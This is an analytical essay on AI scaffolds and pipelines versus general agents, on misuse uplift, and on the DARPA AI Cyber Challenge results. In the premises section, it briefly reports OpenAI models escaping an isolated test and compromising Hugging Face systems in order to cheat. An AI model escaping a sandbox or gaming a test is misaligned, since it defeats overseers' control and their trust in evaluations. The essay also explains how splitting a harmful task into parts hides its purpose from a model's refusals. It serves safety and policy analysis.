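# Purpose-built AI pipelines and the risk of misuse without general agents

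## What is a purpose-built pipeline, and how does it differ from a general agent?

A purpose-built AI pipeline is a fixed or partly fixed sequence of steps that people design for one kind of task, with an AI model doing some of the steps. A general agent is a model running in a simple loop that stays the same for every task. The model plans and carries out the work itself, without a designer laying out the steps beforehand. Either can find, for example, an unknown security flaw in a widely used program, so the result alone is not enough to tell which was used.

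The difference matters to sceptics about AI progress, who give less credit to an impressive result from a pipeline because part of the intelligence behind it belongs to the people who designed the steps. This reasoning is clearly relevant to the fear that AI systems will come to act by themselves, outside their instructions. It is much less clearly relevant to the fear that skilled people will use AI to do harm, because such people can design pipelines too.

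### The model and the software around it

The models discussed here are large language models, which take in text and produce text. A model on its own does only this, so it can write a command but cannot run it or open a file. It keeps no record of an exchange after answering, so each new request must include any earlier information the model needs. The amount of text it can take in at once, called its context window, is limited.

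A scaffold, which many writers call a "harness", is all the software around a model that feeds it context, gives it tools and handles its output. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) lists perception, memory, tool use, recovery from failure and deciding how much computation to spend among a harness's jobs. To run a program, the model writes a command in an agreed format, and the scaffold executes it and adds the output to the model's next input. A pipeline and the bare loop of a general agent are two kinds of scaffold.

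The choice of scaffold affects results even when the model stays the same. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) ran GPT-5 in several scaffolds on a penetration test, in which testers attack a real network with its owner's consent, and found that performance differed between scaffolds. A score therefore reflects both the model and the scaffold, and separating their effects takes further work.

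### From fixed steps to free choice

Anthropic's developer guide *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows from agents by what controls the order of steps. In a workflow, prewritten code moves the model from one step to the next, while in an agent, the model directs its own process and use of tools.

The simplest workflow is a chain. For example, one model call produces an outline, ordinary code checks that the outline meets certain criteria, and another call writes the document. Other workflows sort incoming requests and send each type to its own specialised prompt. In a looser design, the designers decide that the task will be divided, but a central model decides how and assigns the parts to other model calls. In an agent, the model picks an action, the scaffold executes it and returns the result, and the model picks the next action. This repeats until the model declares the job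 finished or reaches a limit, such as a maximum number of rounds. An agent often needs surprisingly little code, and it usually has less human design around it than a pipeline.

Many designs fall between a purpose-built pipeline and a general agent. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) proposes a ladder of five levels, each giving the model more of the method: an open instruction, a broad prompt, a list of skills, an executable skill card and a scripted pipeline. An open task tests whether the model can discover the method, while a heavily scaffolded one tests whether it can execute and adapt a given method. Heavier scaffolding can raise performance while reducing autonomy. Developers also choose different levels for the same task. In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for fully automatic systems that find and repair software flaws, one finalist used models only where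 traditional tools fell short, while the builders of another left as much as they could to the model (Zhang, Park and colleagues, *SoK*, 2026).

### One search, done both ways

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to make the software do something its owners do not want. One example is in FFmpeg, a library that many services use to decode video. FFmpeg divides each frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice each part of the picture belongs to, using the number 65,535 to mean "no slice here". Ordinary videos have far fewer slices than that, but an attacker can make a file with 65,536 slices in a single frame. The slice numbered 65,535 then matches the marker for an empty position, so the decoder treats a neighbour that does not exist as real, writes outside the memory set aside for it, and crashes.

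*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude Mythos Preview found this flaw, which had been in the code for 16 years. Until then it was a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's maintainers don't know about and for which no repair exists. Fuzzing, which means running a program on very many generated inputs to see which make it fail, had missed the flaw, even though FFmpeg has been fuzzed more than almost any other software. The file with too many slices is a proof of vulnerability, an input that triggers the flaw, usually by crashing the program. To carry out an attack, an attacker would also need an exploit, which is code that uses the vulnerability to gain something valuable, such as control of the machine. Carlini and colleagues thought this flaw would be hard to turn into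 an exploit.

Suppose now that a team had gone after the flaw with a pipeline, on the pattern that the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare uses for its own code. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) sets out the stages. A few model calls first map the architecture of the program. Others then hunt, one for each class of attack. Plain code checks that every reported finding has the right form and points to a place that exists, after which a further model call tries to disprove it. Later stages remove duplicates and judge what is left. For FFmpeg, the team would decide to split the library by video format. It would put "writes outside allotted memory" on the list of flaws to hunt, connect a tool that detects such writes, and end the search once each part had been through each hunt. The model would do demanding work at every stage, but it would have chosen none of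 the stages. (Cloudflare's own pipeline is only partly fixed. Its hunting agents can start further hunts, which make up between 9% and 20% of all tasks, depending on the model.)

The search that found the flaw worked differently. Carlini and colleagues put the program and its source code in a sealed environment without internet access, started the model in Claude Code, a general coding scaffold, and gave it a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a security vulnerability. The prompt did not mention slices, tables, or any type of flaw. The model read the code, identified possible flaws, ran the program to test for them, and added debugging code when it chose to. It ended each attempt by either reporting that there was no bug or submitting a bug report with a proof.

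Even this was not purely the work of an agent. The researchers pointed each copy of the model at a different file to keep many copies from finding the same bug, and they ordered the files by having the model rate each one from 1 to 5. They also used a final model call to check whether each report was real and interesting. A general agent in the strict sense would have had to think of these measures itself.

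Both searches proceed in much the same order. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) finds that agents commonly look for vulnerabilities by doing reconnaissance, narrowing the scope, forming a hypothesis and then testing it. Cloudflare's engineers wrote that order into software, whereas Mythos Preview arrived at a similar one from a one-paragraph request.

### What designers contribute

People who build a pipeline put four things into it: decomposition, domain knowledge, tools and verifiers.

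Decomposition means dividing a task into parts small enough for the model to do well. Anthropic says this makes the work slower but more accurate, because each call handles an easier problem. It also helps get around the limits of the context window. Cloudflare began with a single long session, but after about an hour the window filled up and the model lost track of bugs it had already found. A crash erased all progress, and one run caught only about half of the bugs that several runs would catch together. Cloudflare then stored all findings in a database outside the model and gave each call one narrow job.

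Domain knowledge enters mostly through the prompts. Cloudflare's first version was about 450 lines of instructions describing attacker scenarios, bug classes and patterns to look for, and its engineers reused them nearly unchanged in the later pipeline. They consider the prompts the real source of value. Readers of the results are most likely to overlook this contribution, because it is only text and the model's output doesn't show how much of the insight came from the instructions.

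Tools such as a debugger, a fuzzer, or a search function for large bodies of code let the model act on something. Even details of their design that look trivial matter. Anthropic's engineers noticed that their coding agent made mistakes with file names after it moved to another directory. Without changing the model, they made the tool accept only complete file paths, and the mistakes stopped.

A verifier is an automatic check of whether a step in the pipeline succeeded. If a search takes ten steps, all of which must succeed, and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, the search succeeds with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With a perfect check after each step and one retry allowed, a step fails only if both attempts fail, which happens 1% of the time, so the search succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. The second figure is somewhat too high because it assumes that the two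 attempts fail independently, and a model that misreads a piece of code once may well misread it again.

Software security has some very good verifiers. For memory errors, tools can detect the forbidden access as it happens. When Carlini and colleagues used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to find 112 of these bugs in the Firefox browser, every one was genuine. No such tool exists for logic flaws, such as a login page that lets in people it should keep out, because the program never does anything a machine can recognise as forbidden. The pipeline then has to use a weaker check, such as a second model used to challenge the first model's findings.

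When the model is weak, nearly all of a pipeline's capability can come from the components its designers built. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) reports a small test on one program with nine planted flaws. A system built around a very small model found all nine when its hand-made components were switched on, but produced no confirmed crashes for any of them when those components were off.

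### Two worries, and the discount

Misuse is harm done by people who deliberately use AI to cause it. The other worry is that an autonomous agent will cause harm by acting outside its instructions, in the extreme case beyond anyone's control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also lists acute misuse and loss of control as separate risks that more powerful agents bring. The natural measure for misuse is uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with an AI system than with the other means available. If a burglar could have learned the same trick from a library book, a chatbot that teaches it gives no uplift. The risk from autonomous agents depends instead on how much the system can do when no person supplies the method.

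The discount speaks directly to that last point. Put as strongly as possible, it holds that a result which needed a designer for each task is weak evidence that the model could do without one. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes. Compare two hypotheses about a model: that it can work out a method for a new task, and that it can only carry out a method somebody gives it. Success inside a pipeline is about equally probable on both, because the pipeline supplies the method either way. In the terms of Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio

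P(success in pipeline | can find a method) / P(success in pipeline | can only follow one)

is close to 1, and evidence with a ratio close to 1 hardly shifts the odds. It may be a little above 1, since a model that plans well probably also executes well. Success from a bare request is another matter, because it would be surprising if the model could only follow instructions.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the ARC Prize Foundation's benchmark of small, unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. The foundation keeps scores from task-specific harnesses off the official leaderboard because the benchmark is not meant to measure the human intelligence that went into designing a system for it. Early trials supported this choice. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had built by hand. On another game, it scored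 0% with and without the harness, so the high score did not show how well the model would do on other games.

Newer models show the same gap. According to Lehmann and Vahdati, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3 out of 100 on the benchmark's public games in a simple harness, while harnesses that people had steered reached 100 with the same model. Anyone can study the public games, so some of that difference may come from the designers' familiarity with them. But Lehmann and Vahdati argue that if an engineer must inspect the failures and rework the software for every new task, the improvement is in the engineer's understanding, which the engineer transfers into the system by hand.

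The argument depends on the word "needed". A pipeline shows that its designers supplied a method, but not whether the model could have supplied one itself. Lehmann and Vahdati tested this by having models write their own harnesses for the games, with no human edits. Scores across 27 attempts ranged from zero to nearly the maximum.

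## Why would the discount ease worries about agents but not about misuse?

The argument for applying the discount to worries about agents but not to worries about misuse is that an agent acting outside its instructions has nobody to lay out the steps for it, while criminals and hostile states can find people to do so.

### The premises

The argument has two halves. The half about agents runs as follows:

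1. An AI system acting by itself is a serious danger only if its model does well on many tasks without a designer.
2. Success in a purpose-built pipeline is weak evidence that the model can do this.
3. Therefore, success in a pipeline is weak evidence of danger from autonomous agents.

The half about misuse starts from a much smaller requirement:

1. Misuse is a serious danger if there is one seriously harmful task that a pipeline can do, one capable designer who wants it done, and a system that this designer can afford.
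2. Success in a pipeline is good evidence that pipelines can do tasks of that kind, no matter who supplied the method.
3. Therefore, success in a pipeline can be good evidence of danger from misuse.

The logical difference lies in how many cases each worry has to cover. Let S(t, d) mean that the model succeeds at task t in a pipeline built by designer d, and let S(t, none) mean that it succeeds without any designer. The two worries then require:

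- agents: S(t, none) for many tasks t
- misuse: S(t, d) for at least one harmful task t and one designer d who wants t done and can pay for it

The discount blocks the step from S(t, d) to S(t, none). The requirement for misuse does not include S(t, none), so it does not depend on that step. A model could meet the requirement even if it failed at almost everything when left alone.

The claims about agents and about misuse both need some qualification. Most published pipelines do lawful work, so the argument about misuse has to infer from harmless tasks to similar harmful ones. In software security the two are closely related, because a defender who wants to repair a flaw and an attacker who wants to exploit it both have to find it first. In other fields they may have much less in common.

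The first premise about agents is a little too strong. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a paper from a Washington research institute, describes how OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated security test in July 2026 and compromised the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to get information that would help them cheat. This required great skill in one field, not competence in most fields. A more defensible premise is that the model must be able to work out all the steps of some harmful course of action by itself. Success in a pipeline is weak evidence of that too, so the conclusion still holds. But it applies only to evidence from pipelines, and other evidence may still show that agents are dangerous.

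### A worked example

Suppose a criminal group wants to steal a company's files. The job has five stages: learning what software the company runs, finding a vulnerability in it, writing an exploit, breaking in, and copying the files. Suppose also that a model succeeds at each stage with probability 0.6. If it works through the stages unaided, with one try at each, it completes the job with probability

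0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08, or about 8%.

The group's designers now add a verifier to each stage and allow the model up to three tries. A stage fails only if all three tries fail, which has probability 0.4³ = 0.064. Each stage therefore succeeds with probability 0.936, and the whole job with probability

0.936⁵ ≈ 0.72, or about 72%.

The sceptic is right to credit the designers with the other 64 percentage points, because the model has not changed, but the company still loses its files.

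Extra computing alone does not explain the gain. Three complete unaided runs allow up to fifteen tries, the same maximum as the pipeline, but the chance that at least one run succeeds is only about 22%. If an unaided run fails at the fourth stage, the three earlier successes are lost, whereas the pipeline keeps them. Matching the pipeline would take 16 complete unaided runs. That may still suit a group that has money but no designer, as long as it can tell which run succeeded.

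This calculation, like the earlier ten-step one, assumes that tries are independent and that verifiers make no mistakes. Suppose instead that there is a one-in-four chance that the model can't do a given stage, and that it succeeds on 80% of tries at the stages it can do. The average success rate per try is still 60%, but with three tries per stage, the chance of completing a stage is now only 74.4%, and the chance of completing the whole job is about 23%. More tries don't help with a stage the model can't do, so the designers would have to find another tool for it or do it themselves.

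Attackers can test an exploit on their own copy of the software as often as they like, but a failed break-in may alert the company. If the group gets only one try at each of the last two stages, its chance of success falls to about 30%, which is still nearly four times its chance without help.

Researchers measured gains of this kind well before the current generation of agents. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed techniques for improving a model after its initial training, including tools, scaffolds and verifiers. It estimated how many times as much training computation a model would need to match each technique's improvement without using the technique. The answer was more than 5 times for most techniques and more than 20 times for some.

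One of their examples is close to the five-stage job. A model wrote 100 candidate solutions to each mathematics problem, and a verifier, itself a trained model, picked the one most likely to be right. Together they did better than a model trained with about 26 times as much computation. This method used roughly 200 times as much computation per answer, which is a lot for a company with millions of users but may be little for someone who needs one answer.

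Davidson and colleagues concluded that far more people can improve a frontier model in these ways than can afford to train one, and that some improvements could be narrow and dangerous. One system they reviewed connected a model to robotic equipment for making chemicals. Because other people can improve a model after its release, tests before release give only a lower bound on what it can do. Davidson and colleagues suggested that developers apply safeguards before a model reaches the level of capability that would worry them.

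The figures come from models from 2023 and earlier, and from benchmarks that each technique's inventors chose, which may inflate the results. Davidson and colleagues put little confidence in any single estimate. They also left out the cost of human labour, which is the contribution the discount is about.

### If people do all the work

A large enough discount would remove worries about misuse too. If the designers supplied all of the intelligence, the model would give them no uplift, because they could have done the same harm without AI. This is the marginal-risk objection, which holds that only the danger a model adds should count.

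The objection is sound, but it needs a different subtraction from the one behind the discount. In the five-stage example, the designers' contribution is the pipeline's chance of success minus the model's unaided chance, or 72 − 8 = 64 points. The uplift is the pipeline's chance minus the chance the designers would have without the model. It is 2 points if conventional tools would have given them a 70% chance, and 62 points if those tools would have given them 10%. The uplift doesn't depend on the 8%. A result can therefore deserve a heavy discount and still represent a large uplift, because the designers and the model may each be able to do little alone.

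CSIS compares each harmful outcome to a gate at some height, and each actor's skills, money, equipment and access to a ladder. AI adds rungs. A novice may gain many rungs and still end far below the gate, while a skilled team that was already close may need only one or two. In that case, AI helps the novice more but makes the skilled team more dangerous. Much of the public concern is about novices. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not confidently rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. But people who build pipelines are much higher on the ladder than novices.

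In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that the uplift in software security is small because the older tools were already good. For years, fuzzers and programs that work out which inputs lead software down each possible path have found flaws on a scale that no unaided person could match. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders made them standard equipment and had the advantage of fuller access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that language models bring real improvements over these tools, and they do not expect a smooth transition. Their comparison is a good reason to lower estimates of uplift, but not to zero.

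Testing the pipeline without the model would settle much of this. The earlier test on nine planted flaws removed the hand-made components instead, so it showed only that those components were necessary. To find out whether the model was necessary too, someone has to run the components without it, or give the same engineers the best conventional tools and the same amount of time.

Biologists have already run trials with a comparison group. In one study that CSIS cites, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible procedure for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on completing several stages of work. A trial relevant to pipelines would have to recruit skilled people and let one group build with a model.

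Such a trial should also measure more than the success rate. CSIS lists speed, scale, reliability, concealment and the expertise required. Suppose a team can break into one company a month by hand, and its pipeline can attack a hundred in the same month with the same chance of success against each. The uplift is very large, even though the team is no better at any single break-in.

### If too few builders mean harm

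The argument about misuse requires only one willing designer. If N people could build a given pipeline and each has a small, independent probability f of wanting to use it for harm, the chance that at least one does is about 1 − e^(−Nf). With invented figures, for example, if f is one in 10,000, the chance is about 86% when 20,000 people are able to build the pipeline and about 10% when 1,000 are. The risk can therefore be alarming or fairly mild, depending on how rare the skill is.

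There are reasons to think N is growing. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites an April 2026 statement in which international experts warned that better AI for tasks such as designing pathogens is lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse. This is an expert judgement rather than a measurement. If models take over part of the design work, the number of able builders will grow for that reason too.

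The formula also leaves out trade and employment. A builder can sell a pipeline without wanting any particular attack, and one who publishes a pipeline for defensive use may have no harmful aim at all, but someone else can then run it. States can also recruit skilled people and assign them a harmful aim. But a harmful aim is not enough if the builder expects to be caught or can reach the same end more easily by ordinary fraud.

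The best evidence would be a count of lawful teams that have built comparable systems, with the skills and time each needed, and traces of such systems in real attacks or on criminal markets. A lack of known attacks would support the objection, but only weakly. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, notes that there is very little research on how attackers use AI, and that a leading database of AI incidents relies on news reports, which cover a biased selection of cases. Such a database might therefore miss a careful attacker with a good pipeline.

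### If pipelines reach only minor harms

Pipelines work best on tasks that are easy to divide, check by machine, and retry. Causing catastrophic harm may rarely be this kind of task. As CSIS points out, a model may explain how to enrich uranium without supplying the centrifuges, or help design an experiment without supplying the biological materials. It may also write propaganda for people who have no audience.

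If four stages in the five-stage calculation each succeed with probability 0.936, but the last needs a material that the group has only a 1% chance of getting, the whole job succeeds less than 1% of the time. Better software for the first four stages could barely change that. For harms of this kind, the physical stage gives much more protection than the model's weakness does.

Misuse that is easy to carry out can still do serious harm. In the CSIS picture, the height of a gate represents how hard an outcome is to reach, not how bad it is. Kapoor and Narayanan, who are generally sceptical of alarm about AI, list hospitals, power grids, schools and small government agencies among the poorly defended systems at real risk from AI-assisted attacks. An attack on a hospital needs no rare material. Small harms also add up when a pipeline repeats them across thousands of victims.

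Researchers could settle the question by mapping each grave harm stage by stage, showing which stages software can do, which of them an attacker can check in private, and which need materials or people that are hard to get. They could then test the software stages with demonstrations on harmless substitutes, and use records of real attacks to see how much damage followed. The answer will probably differ between fields, so a reassuring result for nuclear weapons would be weak evidence about ransomware, which criminals use to lock up an organisation's data until it pays.

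### Earlier positions

Researchers had separated the two worries long before the present debate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, lists cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions, alongside ordinary unreliability. Evidence about one category may still be relevant to the other, but the classification means that a reassurance about malfunctions needs a separate argument before it covers malicious use.

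K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), published by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, makes a similar argument about AI design. It disputes the assumption that very capable AI must be a single agent with its own goals. Drexler proposed that many services, each with a bounded task, could together provide the same abilities, and that one of them would develop new services. He called this model Comprehensive AI Services. If it can do whatever people would want from a general agent, they have less reason to build one, and the services can help them manage any agents that do appear.

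Drexler did not think this reassurance applied to misuse. He held that services are neutral in their possible uses, that people already do deliberate harm with AI, and that advanced services "could empower bad actors", though they could also help to detect such people and defend against them. He thus separated agents from misuse, as the discount does, but he reasoned from which systems people have an incentive to build, whereas the discount concerns what one can infer from a result. His reassurance about agents was also limited, because services could help someone to build a dangerous agent. In a review of his report four years later, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he wrote that language models had made the risks of the services model "more concrete and urgent", and that general agents might be easier to achieve than he had thought.

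Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about policy. *AI as Normal Technology* treats catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system acts disastrously against the intentions of its developer or user, as a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They expect organisations to keep control of AI and to trust it with important decisions only after it has proved itself in less important ones. (The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that control is enough without alignment.) They also expect AI to affect the economy slowly, because firms take time to build products and reorganise their work. Their later essay points out that this delay does not protect against misuse, since an attacker can do harm without waiting for an organisation to adopt anything. Like the discount, their reassurance about the economy does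 not extend to misuse, because it relies on an obstacle that the attacker does not face.

Their example of phishing, in which an attacker uses deceptive messages to steal passwords, shows how a pipeline's design can itself weaken a safeguard. The attacker's system scans social media, picks out people who have revealed personal information, writes each of them a persuasive email, and uses the stolen passwords. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these tasks is inherently malicious. The harm comes from how the "attacker's orchestration code" combines them, and because the model has no access to that code, it cannot distinguish phishing from marketing when asked for a persuasive email. The argument is strongest for writing the email and weakest for using stolen passwords, but the general point holds. Dividing a harmful task into small parts, which designers may do simply to make the model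 more accurate, also hides the task's purpose from the model.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests is therefore a weak defence against a pipeline, and Narayanan and Kapoor want the main defences to be downstream of the model. They recommend email filters, browser and operating system protections, and user training to counter phishing. They would screen attempts to obtain the materials needed for biological weapons. These defences work the same way whether the attacker used a general agent, a pipeline or no AI at all.

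A model's provider may be able to do more than that suggests. Davidson and colleagues suggested that developers analyse the inputs and outputs of their services and step in when they see a dangerous use. A provider that looks at all the requests from one account may recognise a pattern that no single request reveals. An attacker can make this harder by spreading the requests over several accounts or providers. Such monitoring doesn't work at all for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision.

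## What did the DARPA challenge systems achieve, and how much of it was the engineers' work?

DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. The challenge tested whether fully automatic "cyber reasoning systems" could find and repair flaws in the open-source software that hospitals, utilities and other essential services depend on. The seven systems that reached the final are the best-documented purpose-built pipelines, with public code, budgets and scores. Researchers have also run much simpler tools on the same flaws, which comes close to testing a pipeline without its model.

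### The contest

A semifinal in August 2024 reduced the 42 entrants to seven, and each finalist received $2 million to improve its system over the next year, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second. The scored final began in late June 2025 and lasted about 143 hours. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on commercial models. Under DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), the teams lost access to their own machines when the round opened. As *PatchIsland* (2026) points out, any failure could therefore stop a system permanently.

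The organisers took real programs, such as the file-transfer tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark, and planted flaws in them. They based most of these on historical flaws but wrote them by hand, so that no model could have seen them in training. The 48 scored challenges contained 63 planted flaws, 40 in C code and 23 in Java. In 16 challenges, the systems had to search a whole program. In the other 32, they received a recent change to the code and had to find flaws that the change had introduced or exposed, which narrows the search a great deal. Eight challenges contained no planted flaws, so the systems could find only flaws that were already in the original program.

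Each scored challenge came with one or more test drivers, small programs that pass input to part of the software. Fuzzing specialists also call these harnesses, which is unrelated to the harness around a model. Under DARPA's rules, a vulnerability counted only if some input to a test driver made the software crash, and the proof of vulnerability had to reproduce that crash reliably.

A proof earned one or two points and a repair three to six, with more for early submissions. Systems could earn up to one point for judging whether a warning from a code-checking tool was correct. They could earn up to seven more by grouping the proof, repair and warning that belonged to the same flaw, but a wrong grouping could cost just as much. Finally, the organisers multiplied each challenge's points by an accuracy factor, which Team Atlanta, the eventual winner, gives as

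1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r is the share of submissions that were correct. A system that was right 90% of the time lost almost nothing, while one that was right 40% of the time lost 13%.

DARPA had held a similar contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016. Automatic systems in that contest detected, exploited and patched flaws in simplified compiled programs, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the technical report of the team that won the newer contest. The programs ran on an artificial platform with only seven system calls, the requests a program makes to its operating system. The competitors had no language models and relied on fuzzing and symbolic execution, which works out inputs for different paths through a program. The newer contest used far more realistic software but did not require exploits.

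### Two routes to a crash

An ordinary fuzzer starts from a few sample inputs, changes them at random, and keeps any variant that reaches new code. It works poorly on software that accepts only inputs with a complicated structure. Suppose a program decompresses a file and checks the text inside before it runs the flawed code. Almost any random change to the compressed bytes makes decompression fail, so the fuzzer rarely reaches the check, let alone the flaw.

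Six of the seven teams used models to help with this. The model read the test driver, worked out what input format the driver expected, and supplied better starting inputs, in most systems by writing a short Python program to generate them. For the compressed file, such a program can write suitable text and then compress it correctly. Four systems also used the model during the run, when the fuzzer got stuck at a particular condition in the code.

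Zhang and colleagues describe the other route, in which a model marks places in the code that look wrong, usually with the help of conventional analysis tools, and a filter discards the weaker candidates. An agent then tries to write an input that triggers the flaw. It can read the source code and see the chain of function calls that leads to the suspect line, and in some systems it can also use a debugger. Three teams used two agents for this job, one to get the program to the suspect line and another to shape the input so that the program fails there.

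Most teams connected the two routes. Five passed the inputs the model generated to the fuzzer, including those that failed, because an input that reaches the right function without crashing it may need only a few bytes changed to do so. Three also told the model which code the fuzzer had reached. In both cases, the systems used crashes to verify that an input worked, so they could try many bad ideas at little risk.

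### The repair loop

All seven systems repaired code in roughly the same way. A model received the crash report, looked through the source code, and proposed a change. Ordinary software then rebuilt the program and checked whether the crashing input still crashed it. Six systems also ran the project's own tests. If anything failed, the model got the error messages and tried again. Four systems first diagnosed the cause in a separate step, since a program may crash far from the mistake responsible.

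These checks are slower and weaker than the check for a crash. Team Atlanta needed more than ten minutes to validate one repair to the web server nginx, which limited how many attempts its system could make. A repair can also pass every automatic check and still be wrong, so the organisers tested each one against every team's crashing inputs as well as their own.

Three systems sometimes repaired flaws they had not triggered. This helps when a mistake is obvious in the code but hard to reach. However, the system then has no crashing input to test the repair with. The teams behind these systems limited the number of such repairs and submitted them late.

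### Three designs

A team from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities built Atlantis, the winning system. It split the search for flaws between three largely independent subsystems, so the others could continue if one broke down. The first, for C, relied heavily on specially modified fuzzing and made little use of models. The second worked with any language, left the programs unmodified and used models much more. The third specialised in Java. Atlantis also had eight repair agents of different designs, including two general coding agents that anyone could download, and it accepted the first valid repair any of them produced.

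Buttercup, the finalist from Trail of Bits, used models only where traditional tools fell short. Its engineers used their own expertise to divide the work into well-defined subtasks and set their order in advance. They avoided the most powerful reasoning models because they believed mid-tier models were enough once people had divided the problem well. In the repair stage, one agent diagnosed the cause, another chose a strategy, a third wrote the code, and a fourth analysed failures. Although the models had a narrow role, Buttercup used them heavily. It made over 100,000 requests to them and spent $21,100 on them, more than any other system except Atlantis.

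RoboDuck, built by the security company Theori, gave the models the most freedom. It was organized around a list of suspected bugs, and agents did most of the work of identifying, proving and repairing them, with fuzzing in a supporting role. Team Atlanta credits RoboDuck with three correct repairs made from reading the code alone, without an input that crashed the program. But RoboDuck was still a pipeline, because its engineers had decided that each suspected bug should go through a filter, an attempt at proof and an attempt at repair.

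The results do not show which design was best, because too much else differed between the teams. But Team Atlanta found that small models such as GPT-4o mini often beat larger ones on its specialised tasks. This supports Trail of Bits' belief that dividing the work carefully can make up for a weaker model, at least for models of that period.

### What the systems found and repaired

Together, the seven systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. The percentages vary between sources because the organisers changed the total number of planted flaws. In August 2025, Carney, the programme's manager, gave the total as 70 in the presentation *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, so 77% were found and 61% repaired. DARPA later corrected the total to 63 in *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), which raised the rates to 86% and 68%.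 Zhang and colleagues also use 63. One sentence in DARPA's corrected announcement describes the 68% as a share of the vulnerabilities identified, but the systems repaired 80% of those (43 of 54).

In the semifinal, the systems found 37% of the planted flaws and repaired 25%. The teams then had a year to improve their systems, but they also had newer models, larger budgets and different flaws to find, so the rise from the semifinal to the final doesn't show how much each of these contributed.

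The combined figures also make the individual systems look more successful than they were. The table below shows each system's results. The numbers of correct proofs and repairs are calculated from the submission counts and accuracy rates that Zhang and colleagues report.

| System | Final score | Correct proofs | Correct repairs | Spent on models | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 392.8 | 43 | 31 | $29,400 | $103,300 |
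| Buttercup | 219.4 | 28 | 19 | $21,100 | $39,600 |
| RoboDuck | 210.7 | 34 | 20 | $11,500 | $31,800 |
| FuzzingBrain | 153.7 | 28 | 14 | $12,200 | $75,400 |
| Artiphishell | 135.9 | 28 | 11 | $2,900 | $57,800 |
| BugBuster | 105.0 | 41 | 3 | $1,100 | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 | 1 | $600 | $7,800 |

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. Carney announced 18 of these zero-days, six in C and 12 in Java, with repairs for 11 of the Java flaws. Maintainers had already discovered one of the C flaws independently. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 zero-days in ten projects, 12 of them repaired. Every system had found at least one.

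In *Hack to the Future*, Woeste gives a third figure, writing that engineers reproduced all 27 candidates they received. She works for the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, which helped report the flaws to the projects concerned. The later figures are higher most likely because DARPA announced its count before anyone had finished checking the submissions. But not all 27 mattered for security. Some were already fixed when the engineers got to them, and a public fuzzing service had already found one. Others were not security problems by the project's own standards. For example, the Apache POI project, which maintains a library for reading office documents, tells users to expect errors of any kind when they process a file, so it does not count an input that merely causes an error as a vulnerability.

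The zero-days are still the best evidence that the systems could do more than solve puzzles set by the organisers, because nobody had planted these flaws for them to find.

### What cost $152?

DARPA's announcement says that the systems spent about $152 per "competition task". Carney's slides define this as the cost per success, where a success is a proof, a repair, a judged warning or a correct grouping. One flaw could therefore produce several successes, so finding and fixing a vulnerability could cost more than $152.

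Even on this definition, the $152 figure is hard to reproduce. According to the same slides, the teams spent $359,000 in the final, including $82,000 on models. At $152 per success, the full amount would imply about 2,360 successes. Zhang and colleagues' figures include only 590 scored submissions after duplicates are removed, and about 430 of those were correct. On those figures, each success cost about $830.

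DARPA may have counted duplicates, since Lacrosse alone sent more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. Or it may have divided only the spending on models by the number of successes, which would imply about 540 successes, much closer to the later count. Both explanations are guesses, and $152 is too uncertain to use as a price.

Buttercup spent $39,600 and found 28 vulnerabilities, or about $1,400 for each, including the cost of its 19 repairs. The figure for all seven systems together was higher, at about $6,600 per planted flaw found, largely because several systems often found the same flaw.

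None of these figures includes the engineers' work. Trail of Bits writes that the seven systems took thousands of hours of research and engineering. Each finalist received $2 million for development, about 50 times the cost of running Buttercup in the final.

### The same flaws with simpler tools

Zhang and colleagues tested how many of the 63 flaws basic techniques could handle. To find flaws, they ran plain fuzzing without a language model. They gave each relevant test driver 16 processor cores for up to six hours, repeated this three times, and counted a flaw as found if any run found it. The fuzzing took 8,906 processor-hours in total.

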